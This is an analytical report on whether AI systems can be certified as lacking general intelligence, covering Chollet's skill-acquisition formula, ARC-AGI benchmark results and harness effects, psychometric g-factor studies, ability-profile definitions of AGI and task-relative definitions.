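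OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Skill is better evidence of general intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things.

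### The formula and its parts

In Chollet's setting, the system under measurement writes a skill program, which performs the task. If a neural network learns to play a game, for instance, the training algorithm is the system and the trained network is the skill program. At each training step, the system writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system updates itself using the feedback. After training, the last skill program faces new situations without help from the system. The program's skill is its average result over all possible evaluations.

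The system's intelligence is then

average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ(C) p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The scope is the set of tasks. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on reaching that level. Chollet calls both subjective. He thinks tasks relevant to humans are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents.

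C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that succeeds half the time loses half the credit.

The remaining terms measure information in bits. Let S be the shortest program that reaches θ, and let A₀ be the system before training. K(S | A₀) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given A₀ as input.

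- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains: P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S). Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that training offers. At step t the system is in state Aₜ and receives data dₜ, so E = Σ(t) [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / K(S).
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing from A₀ and the shortest program that is optimal in training, Sₜᵣₐᵢₙ: GD = K(S | Sₜᵣₐᵢₙ, A₀) / K(S).

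Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true", and one of the shortest programs that fit is "true if x is above zero". This program mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. While Legg and Hutter reward an agent for preferring the simplest explanation of its data, Chollet gives no credit for a task that the simplest program that fits the training data can solve.

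### Uncomputable quantities in a ratio

A verifier can estimate p(C) by repeating the training, and skill by testing the trained system. But P, E and GD all consist of shortest-program lengths, which are uncomputable and depend on the reference machine. Chollet fixes a machine and notes that changing it alters these lengths only by a constant. The following argument, derived for this report, shows that the constant can still change a ratio considerably.

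K(S) cancels out, which leaves

GD / (P + E) = K(S | Sₜᵣₐᵢₙ, A₀) / { K(S) − K(S | A₀) + Σ(t) [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] }.

Suppose the numerator is 60 bits and the denominator 40, giving a ratio of 1.5. If switching to another machine shifts each amount by up to 19 bits, the ratio could be as low as 41/59, about 0.7, or as high as 79/21, about 3.8. A system that passes a threshold of 1 on the first machine could therefore fail it on the second. A single shift of 19 bits would be negligible for longer programs, but the denominator includes two complexities for every training step, so over a thousand steps the shifts could total 38,000 bits in the worst case.

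Even with an agreed machine, proving that the ratio is low would be hard. The verifier has to show that the denominator is large compared with the numerator. The part of the denominator that comes from priors can't exceed K(S), so a proof that it is large would also prove that K(S) is large. By Chaitin's theorem, no theory that proves only true statements can prove that K(S) exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is a few thousand bits, the verifier could never prove that a system began with more relevant knowledge than that, even if it did. The same limit applies to the information from any single training step. Identifying S is also hard, because the verifier has to rule out every shorter program.

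### Every skill and a low score

The example below assumes that the verifier could calculate all these quantities, and it uses invented numbers for a scope of ten tasks. For each task, ω × θ is 1, and every system learns all ten tasks every time. A system that scores below 0.5 receives a certificate of non-generality.

| System | GD | P | E | Score | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |
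| Slow learner with vast training data | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.05 | Yes |
| System with vast training before the test | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because information counts as new each time it arrives until the system has absorbed it. The vast data in the last row counts as priors because it came before the test. Both systems have every skill in the scope and receive a certificate.

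Chollet wants scores that measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. When an engineer writes a program that solves a problem, he thinks the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof. The intelligence belongs to the engineer, who could have solved many other problems. He expects a field that rewards skill gained from built-in knowledge or extensive training data to keep producing systems that fail when the task changes.

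But Chollet also accepts skill as the right measure when performing the task is the whole aim. A verifier who worries about harm is in a similar position, because a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether it learned from ten examples or ten billion. Skill gained through extensive training may be brittle, and Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive. That is a reason to expect few systems like those in the last two rows, but it doesn't make them safe to certify if they do appear.

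The definition also lets a developer get a certificate by making a system more capable (another argument derived here). Ignoring small constants, adding Sₜᵣₐᵢₙ to A₀ can't increase the share of the solution that is missing. GD is therefore at most 1 − P, and the ratio is at most (1 − P)/P. If the developer of the quick learner adds knowledge about all ten tasks until P is 0.95, the score can't exceed 0.053. The system then qualifies for a certificate, although its learning method hasn't changed and it knows more than before.

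The score also depends on which tasks it is averaged over. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valuable tasks it can learn. A program that quickly learns one trivial puzzle and nothing else could score 1.2 over its own scope and be refused a certificate, but it would score 0.12 over the ten tasks of the example and receive one. Chollet requires a shared scope for comparisons between systems, and a verifier would have to do the same.

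In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, one speaker doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Such a sign would be enough for recognising general intelligence. Certifying that a system lacks general intelligence requires the converse, that a system without such efficiency isn't generally intelligent. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition, and he regards general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks.

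### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published the definition along with a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the left grid into the right one. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid by drawing the result. Grids can be up to 30 cells wide and high. One rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles. The test-taker gets three attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts.

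The test tries to hold the formula's terms steady without calculating any of them. The puzzles limit priors by requiring only what Chollet takes to be innate human knowledge, such as that objects persist, or simple counting and geometry. They limit experience by providing few examples. Every puzzle is different, and 200 of the original 1,000 were kept private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

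The first human baseline was weak because it showed only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Chollet listed other weaknesses, including that he had not measured generalisation difficulty or established that the results predict performance outside the test.

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5 per cent. In December of that year OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

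ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to check that they were solvable. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the older ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent, and the best competition entry in 2025 reached 24 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

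The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the foundation cites a run by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

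For a verifier, this inflation is the less dangerous error, since it leads to refused certificates. Using the raw score as a stand-in for efficiency can also lead to unwarranted certificates. CompressARC, a method that won an ARC Prize award, trains on one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training and no outside data. It solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's formula might rate it highly for achieving this with so little training and data, but a verifier who looked only at the raw score would certify that it lacks general intelligence.

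### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that the benchmark's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn through action. The benchmark consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

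The games are divided into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for tests run by the organisers, and 55 private ones for competitions (*Schema*, 2026). To keep the games distinct, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This check is a rough, practical version of Chollet's comparisons of program length.

The score for a level is

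(human actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps 25 per cent of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. One that needs ten times as many keeps 1 per cent. Later levels weigh more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them.

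A low average can therefore mean that an agent solves games slowly or not at all. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a plan to cut agents off at five times the human count. If this limit applies to actions, a completed level earns at least 4 per cent, and an average below 1 per cent means the agent completed very few levels.

The human baseline also involves a choice. The Decoder reported that at launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players. By September the foundation described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, based on tests with about 500 members of the public. The reported launch scores also changed. The Decoder listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25 per cent, while the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* listed Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per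 cent. These score changes were tiny compared with the gap to human performance, but near a threshold, changes of this size could determine whether a system is certified as lacking general intelligence.

Newer models soon exceeded these scores. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by Alberto, reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's post *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

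ARC Prize credited the Opus 5 result to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was developed after the test's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on this genre of puzzle.

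*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports the latest results. In December the foundation announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider's adapter. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. Four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the best of them scored 91.25 per cent. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

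### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model keep notes of its choice. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester allows.

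| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A verifier who set the threshold at 50 per cent and tested Astra at medium effort in the Standard harness would have certified it as non-general. With the Provider Adapter, the same model at the same effort scored almost 100 per cent. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so more effort doesn't reliably raise the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent mixed the two harnesses.

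GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown a similar gap in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that it scored 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, and 7.8 per cent without them. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, provided they are available to all customers and testers report them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

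That distinction makes sense for measuring a model's own intelligence, but a certificate for general release has to cover both kinds of harness. A purpose-built harness does not always help, however. Researchers working with Duke University built one by hand that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on a game they knew, but the model scored zero with it on an unfamiliar game.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. This is human parity by the test's measure of efficiency. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

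The verdict would be different if the verifier counted money instead of actions. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Chollet's formula might also change the verdict, because it penalizes a system for its priors. In 2019 he advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra's knowledge of chemistry would hardly count against it in a puzzle game, but earlier training on similar games would, and nobody can calculate how much.

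### What a failure in March was worth by September

In March, a verifier could truthfully have certified that Opus 4.6 earned at most 0.5 per cent of the credit in games that people can solve without instructions. A certificate that named the model, the harness and the scoring rule would still have been true in September. It would not have applied to newer models, one of which scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness less than six months after the launch.

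The certificate was also weak evidence about Opus 4.6 itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose almost fivefold in July without any change to its weights, so a low score in one harness does not bound what the same model can do in another. The March score would not have shown whether Opus 4.6 was close to succeeding, either. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that has nearly worked out the rules can therefore score almost the same as one that has worked out none of them. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games with far more actions than people need, which would have made scores rise gradually.

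## Psychometric measures of generality

ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests one ability, working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Intelligence tests for people cover many abilities, and psychometrics, the branch of psychology behind these tests, studies how the scores relate to each other. Three different quantities from this field are called generality. The g factor measures how strongly scores on different tests correlate across a group of test-takers. An ability profile lists one test-taker's scores on separate abilities. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a third measure, which is whether one test-taker solves nearly all the easy tasks and fails only the hard ones. A certificate has to specify which quantity it refers to, and it can't be the g factor, because that is defined for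 a group of test-takers and not for a single program.

### How to extract the g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, g for general intelligence, lay behind it. One common way to extract g is as follows:

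1. Give the same K tests to many test-takers, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same variance.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the test-takers differ most. This is the first principal component.
4. Work out what share of the total variance this component accounts for. A high share means that one number captures most of the differences between test-takers.

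If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Even if the tests are unrelated, it accounts for 20 per cent, because the first component of five tests always accounts for at least a fifth of the variance. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the share for people is typically 40 to 60 per cent. He also separates the statistical fact that scores correlate from the theory that one mental capacity causes the correlation. Psychologists have proposed other causes, for example that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes.

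The g factor is derived from correlations across a group of test-takers, so it describes the group and gives little information about each member. In a made-up example, three weak programs score 1, 2 and 3 per cent on a maths test, and the same on a language test. The correlation is perfect, and g accounts for all the variance. Three strong programs score 97, 98 and 99 per cent in maths, and 99, 98 and 97 per cent in language. Their correlation is −1, so there is no positive manifold, although every program has nearly mastered both tests.

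A single program does have a position on the first component, which Krakauer calls its G-score. He scales the scores to his sample, so Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model, has 0, GPT-4 has 58, and o1-preview, one of the two strongest, has 100. Adding a much stronger model would lower GPT-4's score without any change to GPT-4. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that anyone can also make the other programs in a population look unusual by adding many copies of an odd specialist. A certificate based on a G-score could therefore become invalid when someone else releases a new program.

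### Correlated scores among language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early factor study, used 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, a larger share than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the benchmarks may have been more alike than the tests in a human battery. People also get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which weakens the correlations between their scores. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what the models show achievement rather than intelligence.

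Krakauer asked whether the factor had changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For these 19, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

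Some of that is due to when the models were released. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks whose scores rise over time will correlate. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. The share dropped to 77 per cent, but every correlation was still positive.

The "fall" in his title comes from comparing shorter periods. The share was 92 per cent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers stopped following one recipe of larger models and more data. After September 2024, the share on four benchmarks was 64 per cent and a second factor seemed to appear, but this period included only four models, too few for a statistical test. Krakauer calls his results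 provisional. Saturation might also explain part of the decline, since average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two earlier periods, and correlations tend to weaken when most models score near the top of a benchmark.

He then removes G from the scores and correlates what is left. Seven of the ten benchmark pairs now correlate negatively, and the average correlation across all ten is −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs, such as knowledge at the expense of coding. A calculation done for this report suggests that most of the effect is arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in G, so removing G is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation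 is exactly −1/4. The negative average would therefore appear even if no ability came at the expense of another. The two pairs that stay clearly positive, competition mathematics with science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

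A strong g factor could still help a verifier indirectly. When scores are positively correlated, a low score on some benchmarks predicts low scores on others, and a large enough sample would let the verifier estimate how often that prediction is wrong. But the prediction holds only for programs of the same kind as those in the sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that even a population with a strong g factor can contain a few extreme specialists. A model trained to fail the tested benchmarks no longer belongs to the sampled population, so the prediction doesn't apply to it.

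### Ten abilities and a total

An ability profile avoids this problem because it describes one test-taker. The most widely used list of human abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which is based on about a century of factor analysis. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

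*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted version to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each and treats a total of 100 as AGI.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
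| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information over days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
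| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability divides into smaller parts. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning consist of full marks for deduction, understanding what other people believe, and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It gets no points for memory storage, where the tests include summarising a story the user shared the day before.

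Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. They accept that graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so its profile is more useful as an example than as a measurement of current AI.

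If AGI means a score of 100 per cent, a verifier can show that a system is not AGI by demonstrating a single gap. This definition passes the absence test easily but does badly on the danger test, since a system that scores 99 per cent would also receive a certificate. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer a dangerous pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI" among the types of AI that might arrive before AGI.

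### How the choice of mean decides the verdict

A verifier could instead set a lower threshold, say 50 per cent. GPT-5's total is the arithmetic mean of its ten ability scores, expressed as percentages:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57.

GPT-5 scores 57 per cent, which is above the threshold, so it can't receive a certificate of non-generality. If the verifier instead used the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5 would score zero because its memory storage score is zero. The verifier would then certify it as non-general from the same test results.

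Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. His coherence-based measure uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. For very negative p, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent, while the arithmetic means he starts from are 27 and 58 (he used an older total for GPT-5).

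He supports these lower figures by comparing them with scores on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a hard reasoning test. Two close matches between percentages on unrelated scales are weak evidence, especially because a benchmark's difficulty depends on which questions its designers keep.

The table shows how a slight change in GPT-5's profile affects each measure. All figures except the published 57 and 24 were calculated for this report.

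| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| Memory storage raised to 1% | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| Memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one ability | 61% | 54% | 54% |

Raising the memory storage score from zero to 30 per cent, which Fourati also simulates, reverses the verdict under both stricter measures. For the geometric mean, just under 14 per cent would be enough. A developer might raise the score enough by adding a memory system after certification.

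The last row involves no change to the model. If storage and retrieval were counted as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent on it and would have had no zero. A verdict that depends on how abilities are divided fails the stability test.

The treatment of zeros is just as arbitrary. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 10^−6. His table then gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Nothing about GPT-5 determines how small the floor should be, yet with ten abilities and one at the floor, making the floor a thousand times smaller halves the result (the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2).

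The choice of how to average scores also arises within each ability. GPT-5's 60 per cent for auditory processing combines perfect speech recognition and a fairly good voice with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and the sounds within words. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would bring this score close to zero. GPT-5's reasoning score would fall from 70 to 19 per cent, or to 5 per cent if every part had equal weight. On that basis, GPT-5 would need many improvements besides a better memory.

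Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead. For example, a system could score 90 per cent overall but have no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. This helps describe a system, but a verifier still has to decide from ten scores whether the system has general intelligence.

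Treating any zero as disqualifying would also misjudge some people. An adult deaf from birth could score zero on auditory processing and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence.

### Generality without capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues arrange tasks by difficulty instead of dividing them into abilities, and call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level. That level can be low, so a simple assistant that does a wide range of easy things may be more general than a brilliant specialist.

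Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

and its spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.

M is larger when an agent's successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability Ψ, the spread S is smallest when the agent's successes are all on the easiest tasks. If an agent solves every task up to difficulty d and none beyond it, then Ψ = d and M = d²/2, so S is zero. Generality is defined as 1/S, which is infinite for this agent.

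The following examples are made up for this report and use difficulties from 0 to 10. An agent that solves 80 per cent of tasks at every level has Ψ = 8 and M = 40, so its spread is √(80 − 64) = 4.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2, nothing harder | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves the same tasks and half of all harder ones | 6 | 4 | 0.25 |
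| Solves 80% at every level | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Solves only tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If general intelligence meant a generality of at least 1, the weakest agent here would be the only one that could not be certified as lacking it. The second agent would be certified, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. A developer could therefore obtain a certificate by teaching a system half of the harder tasks. The formula would also make a program that solves nothing infinitely general, because its spread is zero, so a verifier would need to require a minimum capability as well. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend the two numbers to be read together, but even if a verifier required both, the agent that solves 80 per cent of tasks at every level would be certified as lacking general intelligence, because its generality is too low.

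Their experiments show that capability and generality can vary separately in practice. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series but missed simple ones that followed other patterns. In 12 of 13 comparisons involving people, other animals and machines, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.32 and 0.32. It was 0.92 in the other, an object recognition test, possibly because of how the test was set up.

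In another experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, so there was no dominant g factor. Some people were still very general in the new sense, failing only the hardest mazes.

High generality would be useful to a verifier. By definition, a perfectly general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one. So if it fails a task, it fails every harder one too, and a few failures put an upper limit on what it can do. Failures set no such limit for an uneven agent, which may fail an easy task and still succeed at a dangerous one. To rely on the upper limit, the verifier would first have to know that the agent is perfectly general even on tasks nobody has tested.

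All of this depends on how the verifier measures difficulty. For the letter series, the researchers used Levin's Kt, a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. In a test of 419 programs that classify 150 flowers by species, they tried two difficulty measures. With one, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. With the other, the most capable was a linear classifier and the most general was a support vector machine. The correlation between capability and generality also changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

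A verifier who chooses the measure of difficulty after seeing a program can get either verdict, by an argument derived here. If the program solves some but not all of the tasks on a finite list, the verifier can label the solved tasks easy and the others hard, which makes the program's generality infinite. Reversing the labels makes its generality as low as possible for a program with that many successes. The verifier therefore has to settle the measure of difficulty before seeing the program, as with a reference machine. Basing difficulty on how other programs perform would not avoid the problem, because the result would again depend on the population of programs.

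### Whether human tests fit machines

A more basic objection is that tests designed for people may not measure the same things in machines. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that the general factor in language models comes from training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how the models split text into pieces, and has nothing in common with human g. The paper calls this a theorem, but it defines the factor as a function of these four causes and doesn't prove that there are no others.

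It also reports that eight models all scored 50 out of 50 on a knowledge test, and calculates the probability of this happening by chance as about 10^−120. That figure rules out guessing on yes-or-no questions, but the models could have known the answers. Their identical perfect scores show that the test was too easy to distinguish them.

Krakauer gives better reasons for caution. Human test-takers are separate individuals, while developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones. Many models also train on overlapping text, and companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. This can produce correlations with no equivalent in human tests. He also questions testing models without the tools they normally use, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down.

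Hendrycks and colleagues defend human abilities as the natural starting point because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. To guard against training on the test, they advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They also warn against counting workarounds as abilities, such as when a model keeps a long document in working memory in place of long-term storage, or searches the web because its recall is unreliable. They argue that these substitutes are inefficient and fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

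That is a sensible reason to give GPT-5 no points for memory storage, but a certificate also requires evidence that the missing ability limits what the system can do. Fourati cites evidence from people, whose reasoning depends on working memory, whose learning depends on durable memory, and in whom extreme imbalance between abilities tends to go with impairment. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so the human pattern is a poor guide to what a machine with a missing ability can still do. A verifier who bases a certificate on a missing ability would have to show separately that the system can't do the dangerous tasks without it.

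## Definitions tied to a stated set of tasks or goals

The result of a psychometric test depends on which abilities the designers chose and how they combined the scores. Some researchers make such choices part of the definition by naming the tasks or goals a general system must handle. The verifier then needs no universal prior or reference machine, but the certificate covers only the named tasks or goals.

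### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the usual one-sentence definitions of AGI don't specify a mathematical property. "Human-level intelligence" is too vague because people differ, and nobody has settled which tasks and tools the comparison includes. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible to satisfy if the problems include undecidable ones, such as whether an arbitrary program halts. If someone restricts the problems until a system can solve them all, the system meets the definition only because of the restriction.

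Majumdar proposes calling an agent AGI only relative to four things:

- a family of tasks, each consisting of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it;
- a distribution μ, which gives the probability of each task;
- a performance measure, here scaled from 0 to 1;
- a budget for computation, memory, practice, time and tool use.

The agent then has to meet nine conditions. The central one is breadth, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent scores at least θ on a task drawn from μ. The agent must also adapt with limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, cope with small changes to a task, pursue goals stated in general terms, benefit from tools, estimate its own chances of success accurately, and respect a given set of constraints.

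A verifier has to refute only one of the nine conditions, which makes certificates of non-generality easy to get. We argue that some of these certificates would be absurd. A highly capable system that ignores its safety constraints fails the last condition, so the verifier could certify it as non-general because it is dangerous. The definition also requires tools to raise the average score by some fixed amount, so a system can fail because it already scores too high without them. If the required amount is 0.05 and a system averages 0.97 without tools, no tool can raise its score enough. A verifier worried about danger would do better to keep the breadth condition and drop most of the others.

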